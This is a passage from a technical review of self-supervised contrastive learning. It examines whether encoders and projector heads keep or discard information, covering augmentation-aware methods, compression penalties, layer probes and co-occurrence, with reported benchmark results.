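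Both classification tasks have ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%. The first three rows fit the proposition, since performance on each task was best when the views shared the feature that task needs. The row for all three features is not what a sufficient encoder would produce, because the views shared all three but the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit.

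Tian and colleagues suggest that the background acts as a shortcut, and InfoNCE's ceiling makes this plausible. If almost every video in a batch has a different background, the background is enough to pick out the true partner, and encoding the digit as well lowers the loss only a little further.

The theorems about sufficient codes do not apply to such a network, because they assume an encoder that already keeps everything the views share and cover only what happens to the rest. The experiment also gives a reason for strong alterations that is unrelated to superfluous information. If the alterations destroy an easy shared feature, the network has to use a harder one.

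### Colour, position and flowers

Colour distortion raises ImageNet accuracy because it removes such a shortcut, but some tasks need colour. Hankook Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* by training a ResNet-18 with SimSiam on STL-10, using colour distortion of different strengths. As the distortion grew stronger, the representation shared less information with the image's colour histogram, by an InfoNCE estimate, and accuracy at recognising flower species and kinds of food fell.

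Their remedy, AugSelf, adds a small network that predicts from both views' representations how the alterations differed, for example how much brighter the first view is or how far apart the crops lie. The extra loss from this prediction acts on R, while the usual loss still pulls the projector's outputs together.

A toy version shows why this preserves colour. If colour has only two values, redrawing it at random is the same as flipping it half the time. To predict whether exactly one of the two views was flipped, the extra network has to determine whether their colours differ, which requires R to contain the colour of each view. Given an unaltered image, the trained encoder then includes that image's colour in its output.

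With AugSelf, SimSiam's accuracy on the flower task rose from 59.19% to 72.18%, and on food from 33.99% to 41.58%. Accuracy on STL-10 itself barely changed (85.19% to 85.70%). Predicting only the colour changes gave 71.08% on flowers, and predicting only the crops gave 62.05%, so most of the gain came from colour. AugSelf also helped with position, reducing the error of a linear model that predicted a box around a bird by about a quarter.

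These tests use linear classifiers, so they do not show that colour was absent from the original representation. Hankook Lee and colleagues used a linear classifier to identify which of the six possible orders an image's red, green and blue channels were in. Its accuracy was 24.66% with plain SimSiam and 60.49% with AugSelf, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Przewięźlikowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023) get a similar effect without an extra loss in *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector*. Their method, CASSLE, gives the projector the representation together with a list of the alterations, including the position of the crop, the strength of the colour changes and the amount of blur.

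In the toy version, the projector can use the list to undo a colour flip and recover the image's original colour. The two outputs can then agree on 3 bits (shape and colour) instead of 2, because the list has made colour shared information. The ordinary loss now rewards an encoder that keeps the colour in R, since the projector needs it there to undo the change. This cannot work for irreversible alterations, such as converting an image to grey.

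The trained projector used the list. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues gave it a wrong list for one of the two views, its outputs for partner views became less similar in 92% of cases. They also used InfoNCE to measure how easily partners could be matched at successive layers. Partners were harder to match from CASSLE's representation than from the original method's, but about equally easy to match from the projector outputs. CASSLE's projector was therefore doing more of the work of removing information about the alterations.

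With a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, CASSLE improved accuracy on all 13 other datasets tested. Accuracy on flowers rose from 82.43% to 86.51%, against 85.70% with AugSelf. Preserving colour could explain the gain on flowers, but accuracy at recognising car models rose even more, from 33.86% to 38.82%, and paint colour is little help in identifying a model. The list of alterations may therefore help training in other ways too. With Barlow Twins, CASSLE raised accuracy on flowers by less than a point, from 87.13% to 87.99%, and AugSelf slightly lowered it.

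### Penalising what the views do not share

If the multi-view assumption holds, an explicit penalty on superfluous information should do no harm and should help most when labels are scarce. Federici and colleagues' large gain on handwritten digits with ten labels fits this prediction. But they chose small shifts and pixel noise that left the digit recognisable, so the assumption held by design.

In their largest experiment with natural images, Federici and colleagues used Flickr photographs as one view and the users' tags as the other. They trained encoders with the penalty weight β at 0, 0.001 and 1, and a classifier then assigned topics to the photographs. The largest weight gave much better results when the classifier had few labels but slightly worse results when it had all 10,000. They think the loss arises because the tags do not contain everything the photograph shows about its topics.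 The theory predicts this pattern when the two views share most but not all of what the task needs, because a smaller code needs fewer labels but lacks some information that a classifier with enough labels could use.

Federici and colleagues also tested the same penalty on a search task, where a hand-drawn sketch has to retrieve photographs of the same kind of object. With β = 1, the mean average precision was 0.856, against 0.810 for the best earlier method and 0.008 without the penalty. Very little of the gap between 0.856 and 0.008 can come from discarding information. Sketches and photographs have separate encoders, and without the penalty nothing makes the two encoders use the same code, so the distance between a sketch and a photograph is meaningless. Federici and colleagues included the 0.008 score only for completeness. They had also paired sketches with photographs by class, which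 brings labels into the training.

Lee and colleagues' compressed versions of SimCLR and BYOL provide evidence at a larger scale. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet. In the last three rows, the classifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on altered or unusual ones.

| Test | SimCLR | C-SimCLR | BYOL | C-BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
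| ImageNet, all labels | 70.7% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | 63.3% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 49.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 35.0% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Other styles of image | 18.3% | 19.6% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds | 18.7% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 25.5% |

The gains grow as labels become scarcer, which fits Shamir and colleagues' bound. Lee and colleagues tried several values of the penalty weight β in 300-epoch runs of C-SimCLR. Accuracy rose from 69.7% at β = 0 to 70.2% at β = 1, then fell back to 69.7% at β = 1.5, and training collapsed at β = 2. C-BYOL also performed best at β = 1.

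### Information, noise or smoothness

It is less clear that discarding information caused these gains. C-SimCLR adds two things to SimCLR, noise in the outputs and the penalty. Plain SimCLR reached 69.0% in the 300-epoch runs, so noise alone accounted for 0.7 of the 1.2 points gained. On corrupted images, it accounted for 2.9 of the 3.8 points. Noise also limits how much information an output can carry, so even the version without the penalty (β = 0) is somewhat compressed. With BYOL, noise alone changed nothing, and the 0.8-point gain appeared only with the penalty.

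Lee and colleagues' other explanation is that the penalty makes the encoder smoother. They tested this by raising and lowering the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of images and comparing the outputs. In all eight cases, C-SimCLR's outputs changed less on average than SimCLR's.

Smoothness and compression are hard to separate here, because the test used the same kinds of colour change as the training. An encoder that has discarded hue will pass the test perfectly, but one that keeps hue and responds to it a tenth as strongly will also do well, even though a reversible rescaling discards no information.

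One result in Lee and colleagues' appendix does not fit the information account well. SimCLR's crops normally cover at least 8% of the image. When they raised the minimum to 50%, the two views shared more. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 61.4% and C-SimCLR's from 70.2% to 64.3%, so the advantage of compression grew from 1.2 points to 2.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes irrelevant information that the larger crops leave in. But both views contain that information, and the exact penalty, I(V1;Z1|V2), applies only to information that one view lacks. Something else must explain the larger gain, perhaps the noise or the stronger pull between partners.

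C-SimCLR, the compressed encoder, also had higher accuracy than SimCLR on all 11 of the other datasets that Lee and colleagues tried, with gains of 0.5 to 3 points. Accuracy on Flowers rose from 88.4% to 89.0%, when it should have fallen if the penalty had removed colour from the representation. But the penalty acts on Z and the classifier uses R, so R may have kept the colour even if Z lost it.

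### Rewarding what the views do not share

Wang and colleagues instead added a reward for information about the input. The table compares the version that reconstructs the view from the representation with the SimCLR baseline. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the two smaller datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all for 200 epochs.

| Trained on | Tested on | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
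| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76% | 85.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.81% | 54.16% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 78.74% | 79.21% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.25% | 94.73% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01% | 61.60% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.86% | 63.56% |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.52% | 94.53% |

The reward hardly changed accuracy on the training dataset but raised it a lot on some others, especially when the encoder had trained on few images. It also helped the encoder find and outline objects, where local detail matters. Average precision for detection rose from 45.5 to 48.1 on Pascal VOC and from 38.6 to 39.3 on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. For outlining objects on COCO, it rose from 33.9 to 34.5. The ImageNet baseline of 61.01% is weak, partly because Wang and colleagues lacked the resources for SimCLR's usual batch size and training length.

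They tried weights from 0.001 to 10 for the reward. Accuracy rose and then fell as the weight increased, as it did for the compression penalty. They assumed that a larger weight preserves more information but did not measure the information itself.

Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence that ordinary training discards too much comes from longer runs. When they extended SimCLR's training on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 600 epochs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose while its average accuracy on the other datasets fell. With the reward, accuracy on the other datasets was significantly higher. They conclude that the network gradually specialises in what the views share, but overfitting to a small dataset could produce the same pattern. When the network was trained on STL-10, longer training also lowered accuracy on STL-10 itself. Either view of an image of ordinary quality should reveal its class, so specialising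 in what the views share may not explain that drop.

The reward also helped encoders trained with labels. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 and added a version of the reward that spreads representations apart. Accuracy on flowers rose from 46.14% to 53.15%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 93%. Labels also define a narrow target, so the extra information could well be the cause of the gain on flowers. But spreading representations apart also counteracts dimensional collapse, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

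Wang and colleagues also tested compression by adding Federici and colleagues' penalty to SimCLR. Accuracy rose from 85.76% to 86.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.81% to 43.88% on flowers. Adding only noise gave 85.81% and 44.41%. From these small changes they conclude that SimCLR's codes were already close to minimal. The test is weaker than it looks because they chose the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would rule out any penalty strong enough to lower accuracy there.

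At face value, Lee and colleagues improved performance on new datasets by compressing information, while Wang and colleagues improved it by preserving information. The two results are compatible if the compression penalty mainly affects Z and the preservation reward mainly affects R. Both terms may also help for reasons that have little to do with how much information is kept. None of these experiments measured the task information in R with and without the added term, so they don't show which explanation is right.

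### Words, voices and sensors

Altered copies of one photograph share most of their content. Views from different sources, such as a video and its soundtrack or a patient's records and the readings of a bedside monitor, can each contain a lot that the other lacks. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, divide the information that two such views give about a task into three parts:

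I(V1,V2;Y) = S + U1 + U2

S = I(V1;V2) − I(V1;V2|Y)

U1 = I(V1;Y|V2) and U2 = I(V2;Y|V1)

S is the task information that the two views share, and U1 and U2 are the task information unique to each view. The multi-view assumption amounts to assuming that U1 and U2 are both close to zero. By Liang and colleagues' first theorem, standard contrastive learning with minimal codes captures S but none of U1 or U2.

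The division fails when a task depends on how the views combine. Suppose each view is an independent coin flip and the task is to say whether the coins differ. Either coin alone gives no information about the answer, but together they determine it, so I(V1,V2;Y) is 1 bit. U1 and U2 are also 1 bit each, so S is −1. The theorem would then imply that the learned codes hold −1 bit about the task, which is impossible, since the correct amount is 0. Real tasks can have this structure too. For example, sarcasm, which Liang and colleagues use as an example, often shows in a contradiction between the words and the speaker's face or voice.

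Their method, FactorCL, trains separate representations for the shared and the unique parts. To capture U1 it uses the identity

U1 = I(V1;Y) − I(V1;V2) + I(V1;V2|Y)

The method replaces each added term with a lower bound and the subtracted term with an upper bound, so training raises a lower bound on the whole objective. InfoNCE supplies the lower bounds, and the critic it trains also supplies the upper bound, so no separate critic has to be trained.

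Without labels, FactorCL replaces Y with altered copies of the inputs. The alterations must leave the task information intact and change everything else. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the caption of a picture describes a car as being as fast as a cheetah. The highway in the picture also suggests speed, so the alteration may flip the picture but not crop out the highway. FactorCL therefore does not assume that the two sources share everything relevant, but it makes a similar assumption about each input and its altered copy.

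Liang and colleagues first tested FactorCL on artificial data generated from three hidden vectors, one unique to each view and one common to both. They estimated that a SimCLR representation of the first view held 4.45 bits about that view's unique vector and 12.61 bits about the common one. The FactorCL representation meant to capture unique information held 7.83 and 9.47 bits. It kept more information about the unique vector than SimCLR did, but still held more shared than unique information.

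The next table gives accuracies on real data. The method in the third column adds contrastive learning within each source to the usual matching between sources, and uses separate encoders for the two kinds of learning. The last column shows results for a version of FactorCL that uses the task's labels instead of altered copies.

| Task | Matching between sources only | With matching within each source | FactorCL | FactorCL with labels |
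|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prediction (MIMIC) | 66.67% | 65.49% | 67.34% | 76.79% |
| Sentiment in monologues (MOSEI) | 71.03% | 71.07% | 74.88% | 77.34% |
| Sentiment in YouTube videos (MOSI) | 46.21% | 52.37% | 52.91% | 70.69% |
| Humour in talks (UR-FUNNY) | 50.09% | 59.91% | 60.50% | 63.52% |
| Sarcasm in TV shows (MUStARD) | 53.48% | 53.91% | 55.80% | 69.86% |

On the humour task, matching between sources did no better than guessing, so the information they shared was of little use for it. Matching altered copies within each source recovered most of the shortfall on both this task and MOSI. FactorCL's additions raised scores by about half a point on those two tasks and by two to four points on the others. On another task, which pairs images with figurative captions, FactorCL tied at 95.18% with a simpler combination of the two kinds of matching.

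Labels helped much more, adding about 18 points on MOSI and 14 on sarcasm, so altered copies are a poor substitute for the task in these cases. These results only partly support the case for preservation. The networks lost information that the tasks needed, but keeping more of everything helped much less than selecting what to keep.

### One encoder for many tasks

Two views made by ordinary alterations of a photograph seem to share nearly everything needed to name its main object. Adding a reward for unshared information changed ImageNet accuracy by about half a point. Shared information is more clearly insufficient for identifying a flower's species, locating a bird or judging the tone of a joke. ImageNet accuracy, still a standard measure for comparing methods in 2026, is therefore a poor guide to how much a method loses on other tasks.

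A general-purpose encoder has to serve both kinds of task, and each new task adds a constraint to Tian and colleagues' proposition. In the toy table, only the first two rows serve both shape and colour. If a third task needs position, the two views must be identical, and then no information is superfluous, so there is nothing to compress. But identical views also keep every shortcut, such as the shared background in the videos. The network may learn very little from alterations mild enough for every task, and stronger alterations remove information that some task needs.

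Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid this with LooC, which gives different alterations their own contrastive objectives, so that one part of the network can stay sensitive to colour while another ignores it. Hankook Lee and colleagues report that the version of LooC that preserved both colour and rotation raised accuracy on flowers from 67.9% to 70.9% with five labelled examples per class, but lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes used for training from 81.0% to 79.2%. In their own runs with the same contrastive method, AugSelf raised both scores, from 78.5% to 81.7% on flowers and from 81.0% to 82.4% on ImageNet. Improving accuracy on one task therefore doesn't have to reduce it on another, at least on this scale.

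AugSelf and CASSLE depend on a list of numbers that describes each alteration, so they can protect only the features the designer thought to list. They also cannot restore what an alteration has deleted. For example, if a crop leaves out the bird, the crop's coordinates do not reveal the species.

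## What is present before the projector and missing after it?

According to the third position, the encoder's output, R, holds information that the projector removes before it reaches the loss. Researchers can test this in a trained network by trying to recover the same feature from R and from the projector's output, Z. The test doesn't require estimating mutual information, but it may miss a feature that is present but hard to extract.

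### Probing one layer at a time

In an early test of this kind, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on SimCLR's R or Z to predict which transformation an image had undergone. The classifiers trained on R were much more accurate. Each view goes through its own random transformation, so partner views do not share this information. SimCLR therefore does not compress R down to only what the views have in common. Image classification was also more accurate from R than from Z, by more than 10 percentage points.

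Bordes and colleagues trained a linear probe on R and on each layer of a three-layer projector. For self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 percentage points lower at the last projector layer than at R. In a network trained with class labels, accuracy was highest at the last projector layer.

The size of the gap depends more on Z than on R. When Bordes and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature and the learning rates of Barlow Twins and BYOL, probe accuracy hardly changed on R but changed a lot on Z. A method can therefore have a large gap without having a good R.

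ImageNet accuracy also doesn't reveal which features go missing. Bordes and colleagues rendered artificial scenes in which they controlled an object's rotation, the floor's colour, and a spotlight's colour and position. They trained SimCLR on these scenes and tried to predict each setting from each layer with linear regression. The settings were easiest to predict before the projector, as the third position suggests. But while the object's rotation was easiest to predict from the last block of the encoder, the spotlight's colour was easiest to predict from the block before it. Some features therefore become harder to predict inside the encoder itself.

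The best layer can also come after R, inside the projector. With SimCLR trained on ImageNet, R was best for classifying ImageNet photographs with all the labels, but the first projector layer was best for satellite images, rendered scenes of simple objects, and ImageNet with only 1% of the labels. That layer can't hold more information than R, so where it does better, it must be because a linear classifier can use its contents more easily or with fewer labels. The result with 1% of the labels fits Shamir and colleagues' bound, which favours smaller codes when labels are scarce.

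If Z discards what the training pairs do not share, the gap between R and Z should depend on how engineers choose those pairs. Bordes and colleagues found that Z beat R when they paired images from the same class, which requires labels. They also paired each image, without labels, with its nearest neighbour according to a network they had already trained, and the advantage of R over Z shrank considerably on several tasks. Two photographs of similar things share less incidental detail than two crops of one photograph, but they are more likely to share what a classifier needs.

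A network trained with labels can show the same dependence on the task. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a projector on 250 ImageNet classes. The end of the projector worked best for new images of those classes, but an earlier layer worked best for other groups of 250 classes. This training involved no views, so useful information can also be lost near the training objective outside self-supervised learning.

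### Missing or only harder to read

Bordes and colleagues used linear probes, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the projector kept the information but made it harder for a linear probe to use. Chaudhry tested this on a small SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10 by adding a more powerful probe, a small neural network.

| Probe | Accuracy from R | Accuracy from Z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.27% | 37.55% | 14.72 points |
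| Small neural network | 55.46% | 43.56% | 11.90 points |

The stronger probe closed about a fifth of the gap, so some of the information that a linear classifier misses in Z is still there in nonlinear form. The remaining 11.90 points could reflect information that Z has lost, or information that would take an even stronger probe or more labels to recover. Z had plenty of room, since it had 2,048 dimensions in this network and R had only 512.

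Chaudhry also rotated images and measured how far apart the rotated copies of one image lay in each space. The average squared spread was almost 22 times smaller in Z than in R, but most of that difference is a change of scale. The distance between copies of one image fell by a factor of 4.8, and the distance between classes fell by a factor of 3.9. Relative to the distance between classes, the copies moved closer by a factor of only 1.2. The ratio of the two distances also varied more among the 15 sets of copies than it did between R and Z, so the measurement is only weak evidence that the projector selectively compresses rotation.

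### Images generated from R and from Z

A probe can only test for features that someone has thought of and labelled. Another approach is to reconstruct an image from the representation and see what survives. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) did this by searching for an image whose features match a given R or Z. The images recovered from R looked more useful for classification than those from Z, but each search gives only one low-quality image.

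Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to produce images from representations. They trained a separate model for each kind of representation. Each model can generate many different images from one representation. Features that stay the same across these images must come from the representation, and the model did not get the other features from it.

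When Bordes and colleagues put an image generated from R back through the encoder, its representation was nearly always closer to the original image's than to any other validation image's. For the self-supervised encoders, the original's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16, where 1 is the closest.

They then altered a test image and checked whether the generated images changed with it. Images generated from R reflected changes in the object's size, in the background colours, and from colour to greyscale. They did not reflect vertical shifts, so the encoder had already become insensitive to those. Images generated from Z still reflected the object's size, but not the background colours or whether the picture was grey. In a second comparison, images generated from R also kept an animal's pose, while those generated from Z varied much more.

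The third position predicts this pattern for colour. Object size fits less well, because random crops change it and a perfectly compressed Z might be expected to drop it. Size may remain in Z because partners partly share it. Two crops of a close-up both tend to show a large object, and a minimal code can keep a partly shared feature in full, as in the toy example where partners' colours matched three times in four.

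This evidence is limited because Bordes and colleagues judged the features by eye from a small number of samples. A feature that varies across the generated images may also still be present in Z, because the diffusion model may have failed to use it. However, R scored about 8 to 10 points higher than Z on the ImageNet probe for the four self-supervised methods whose representations they visualised, so the images and the probe results both indicate that R holds more usable information.

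Generated images also show that the missing information depends on the training pairs. In their later work on guillotine regularisation, Bordes and colleagues used a photograph of a golden retriever to generate images from each layer of two SimCLR networks. The breed disappeared in the last layers of the projector in the network trained on altered copies, but survived in every layer of the network trained on pairs from the same class.

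### Counting the dimensions

Dimensional collapse is a third kind of evidence, because Manna and colleagues found that it occurs in whichever layer feeds the loss. Without a projector, later tasks have to use that same layer.

Fewer dimensions do not have to mean less information, since a single number can tell all sixteen toy images apart. Chaudhry examined public networks released with their projectors and found that DINO's projector reduced the number of dimensions the representation occupied, while VICReg's increased it. VICReg's loss directly penalises correlated coordinates, so its projector has to supply the extra dimensions. Counting dimensions is therefore a poor way to measure what a projector discards, but it can show which layer the loss has damaged.

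Manna and colleagues asked whether collapse makes the projector useful. They reasoned that if a narrow output helps by filtering information, then forcing some of the encoder's 512 outputs to a constant should help a network without a projector. The table gives their results for SimCLR with a ResNet-18. They classified each image by the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours in R.

| Training set-up | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
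|---|---|---|
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% |
| No projector, 32 outputs fixed at zero | 84.7% | 52.5% |
| No projector, 112 outputs fixed at zero | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| No projector, 312 outputs fixed at zero | 83.2% | 49.4% |
| No projector, loss applied to part of R | 85.2% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary projector | 86.1% | 56.3% |

Forcing a collapse gave almost no benefit at best and did harm when it was severe. Manna and colleagues conclude that the projector is not only an information bottleneck. The result counts against the idea that a low-dimensional output is useful in itself, but it does not test the third position, which depends on having a layer before the bottleneck. In these networks the classifier uses the constrained layer itself, so whatever the constraint removes is also lost to later tasks. Fixing some outputs also does not determine which information is discarded, and a network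 can still encode the colour and the shape in the remaining outputs.

The fifth row comes closer to a test. It uses DirectCLR, a method from Jing and colleagues that has no projector and applies the loss to only some of the encoder's outputs, while later tasks use all of them. The outputs left out of the loss still carry useful features because each ResNet block adds its input to its output, which passes earlier features along. In Manna and colleagues' runs, leaving these outputs out of the loss recovered 0.7 of the projector's 1.6-point advantage on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 of its 3.5-point advantage on CIFAR-100.

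They also tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty that kept the rows of the last layer's weight matrix close to perpendicular and of equal length, so that no direction could shrink away. Without a projector, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (from 45.82% to 46.82%). An ordinary projector raised accuracy much more on the two CIFAR datasets. The penalty reduced the collapse without removing it, so collapse could still be the main problem, but these experiments don't show that fixing it alone would replace the projector.

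### Changing what the projector lets through

The comparisons so far describe networks after training. Ouyang and colleagues intervened during training, making the projector pass on less information and then measuring the accuracy of R. They did this in three ways:

- The regularised projector adds a penalty to the loss, based on a matrix-based estimate of the information that R and Z share.
- The discretised projector rounds each output to a fixed number of levels, 30 for SimCLR and 3 for Barlow Twins.
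- The sparse projector has a very wide hidden layer in which only the most active units keep their values and the rest are set to zero.

All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the accuracies come from a linear classifier on R. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary | Regularised | Discretised | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 87.47% | 87.73% | 88.50% | 88.16% |
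| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | 89.00% | 89.32% | 89.38% | 89.48% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 58.12% | 59.38% | 60.16% | 61.99% |
| CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins | 64.16% | 66.31% | 65.18% | 68.15% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 67.36% | 68.42% | 68.38% | 68.48% |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.96% | 71.30% | 71.68% | 71.86% |

Every modified projector beat the ordinary one, by 0.3 to 4 points. When Ouyang and colleagues gradually strengthened any of the three constraints, accuracy first rose and then fell, as expected if the ordinary projector lets through somewhat too much information. They chose the strength for some of these runs by trying several values, which slightly favours the modified projectors.

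It is less certain that the gains come from discarding information, because the constraints still leave a large capacity. SimCLR's projector had 256 outputs on the CIFAR datasets, which can record over 1,200 bits at 30 levels each. In the sparse projector for CIFAR-100, 100 of 100,000 hidden units stay active, and the choice of which 100 could by itself record over 1,100 bits. Telling all 50,000 training images apart takes fewer than 16 bits. Neither constraint forces Z to discard an image's colour, although training may have made it do so.

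The sparse projector's hidden layer is also about fifty times as wide as the ordinary one's, and Cosentino and colleagues' geometric argument gives a reason to expect that a wider projector constrains the encoder less. A fair test of sparsity would compare the sparse projector with an equally wide one in which all units stay active.

The modified projectors seem to help partly by leading the encoder to arrange the same information in a more linear form. On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a nonlinear classifier. The advantage of the regularised projector fell from 1.26 points to 0.57, and that of the discretised projector from 2.04 to 0.96. If the gain came only from R holding more information about the classes, a stronger classifier should have been able to use that information at least as well.

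Appalaraju and colleagues found that an untrained nonlinear projector with random weights gave better representations than no projector, and concluded that the nonlinear transformation itself is useful, apart from anything its layers learn. Random weights can't selectively discard colour, so a learned filter may add to the benefit but can't explain all of it.

### What a correlation between surrogates can show

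Ouyang and colleagues base their case that information is responsible on a correlation. They trained SimCLR 16 times on each CIFAR dataset, varying the projector's depth and width, removing it, or changing the training settings. For each network they estimated the two bounds on I(Y;R), and both correlated strongly with accuracy.

Neither estimate is a bound, because Ouyang and colleagues replace the quantities in the theorems with stand-ins. They use the negative of the contrastive loss computed on R for the information that R shares with the training signal, and a matrix-based score for I(R;Z). They also leave out the terms they treat as constant. A correlation of this kind can show that the combined score helps predict which projector will do well, but not that the theorem is the reason, since the score might track accuracy for other reasons.

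One such reason is built into the score, because the contrastive loss on R is low when partner views lie close together in R and different images lie far apart. Wang and Isola found that these two properties accompany high accuracy, and their analysis does not use a projector or a bottleneck. Ouyang and colleagues also report that the estimated bounds rise during training along with accuracy, but this adds little evidence because many measurements improve as a network trains.

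To isolate the other term, they compared groups of six networks with almost the same contrastive loss on R. Within each group, accuracy rose as the matrix-based score for R and Z fell, with a correlation close to -1. This is their best evidence, although six networks per group is few. It is unclear, however, what a lower score means. The table gives the score for three toy projectors, using Ouyang and colleagues' version of matrix-based information. R consists of four numbers, with s1 and s2 for shape, c for colour and p for position.

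| Projector | True I(R;Z) | Matrix-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies R | 4 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Scrambles R reversibly, as in the earlier example | 4 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Outputs only the shape | 2 bits | 0.58 bits |

The projector that discards half the information scores higher than the one that discards nothing. The score measures how closely the pattern of similarities among images in Z resembles the pattern in R, and a projector can lower it by rearranging the images. A correlation between this score and accuracy is therefore consistent with a good projector changing the geometry a great deal, whether or not it filters anything out.

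Penalizing the score directly improved accuracy only up to a point. A penalty a thousand times stronger lowered the score from 1.28 to 0.36, but it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 59.38% to 50.72%, well below the 58.12% of ordinary SimCLR. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the stronger penalty also damaged the agreement between R and the training signal, and their combined score does rank this network last. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that passing less from R to Z helps only while something else protects the content of R, and that something is not specified in the theorems.

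### Which objects appear together

*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, by Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, found that the projector's layers express object co-occurrence better than R does, whereas in the evidence so far Z has appeared to be a reduced version of R.

Two random crops of a photograph can show different objects, such as a mug and some food on a dining table. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers drew a million pairs of ImageNet crops with the usual settings and had a trained classifier name the object in each crop. About 15% of the pairs appeared to show different kinds of object. This estimate is rough because it relies on the classifier's guesses, which are probably less reliable for small crops. Training on such pairs makes the network's outputs more similar for objects that tend to appear in the same scene.

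To look for traces of this, the researchers cut single objects out of photographs so that the background could not reveal the scene. They averaged each layer's output for each category of object and measured how similar the categories were to one another. They then compared these similarities with how often the categories appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows tau multiplied by 100 for DINO with a vision transformer. The third column uses the same measure to compare the network's similarities with human judgements of which objects are alike, and the last column shows how often the network could match an object to its category from one example.

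| Layer | Agreement with co-occurrence | Agreement with human judgements | Category named from one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9.0 | 30.5 | 92.9% |
| Projector, first block | 21.5 | 28.5 | 92.3% |
| Projector, second block | 33.4 | 31.1 | 90.3% |
| Projector, third block | 13.9 | 28.0 | 89.3% |

Agreement with co-occurrence peaks in the middle of the projector and is lower at its output, Z. Category classification accuracy falls steadily with depth, reaching 86.0% at the projector's final layer. Accuracy declined in all five networks, much more steeply in some. In BYOL, it fell from 89.9% to 71.7%.

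The projector's advantage on co-occurrence was smaller with a much larger set of 1,002 categories. DINO scored 39.8 at R and at best 43.3 in the projector, while BYOL scored slightly lower in the projector than at R. The table's first two measures also favour the projector, because each block's entry is the highest value among several layers, while R has only one value. Given this bias, DINO's improvement on human judgements, from 30.5 to 31.1, is too small to mean much. The other four networks showed larger gains, such as 17.7 to 23.5 for VICReg and 18.3 to 22.7 for BYOL.

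This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the projector only makes it easier to see what R already contains about co-occurrence. Suppose that in the toy world s1 records whether a shape belongs in a kitchen or a garden, and s2 separates the two shapes of each kind. In R, averaged over colour and position, two different kitchen shapes have a cosine similarity of 0, because they agree on s1 and disagree on s2. A kitchen shape and a garden shape with the same s2 also have a similarity of 0. If the projector doubles s1 and drops colour and position, the first similarity becomes 0.6 and the second −0.6. Comparing outputs now makes the setting obvious, although the projector has removed information and added none.

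The projector's layers therefore discard some information and reorganise the rest. Z or a layer near it may do better on tests that use similarities, while R does better on tests of the exact category or the colour. Bordes and colleagues' finding that the first projector layer is best for some tasks is consistent with this.

The researchers also tested whether co-occurrence helps training. They randomly assigned the 1,000 ImageNet classes to 300 groups, so boats and elephants might share one. In 30% of the positive pairs, the second image came from a different class in the same group. This raised accuracy at classifying ImageNet images by up to 5.52 points compared with training without such groups, but larger shares of these pairs lowered it again. The experiment shows that repeated co-occurrence can help even when the paired images show different kinds of object, which appears to support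 the third position strongly. It doesn't show how much natural co-occurrence contributes, because the groups come from the class labels. With about three classes in each group, the pairs give the network information about which few classes belong together, which ordinary self-supervised training never provides.

### Whether to keep the projector

Researchers in 2026 still usually discard the whole projector, as Chaudhry describes. The layer-by-layer results suggest this is a sensible default but not always the best choice. Bordes and colleagues recommend testing several layers for each new task, and point out that researchers had known since 2020 that a projector layer can outperform R when labels are few. Most papers introducing new methods have continued to report results only for R.

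According to the co-occurrence study, the developers of large models such as DINOv2 do not publish their projector weights. People who use those models can therefore work only with R, and outside researchers cannot test the projector's layers to see whether the same pattern holds.
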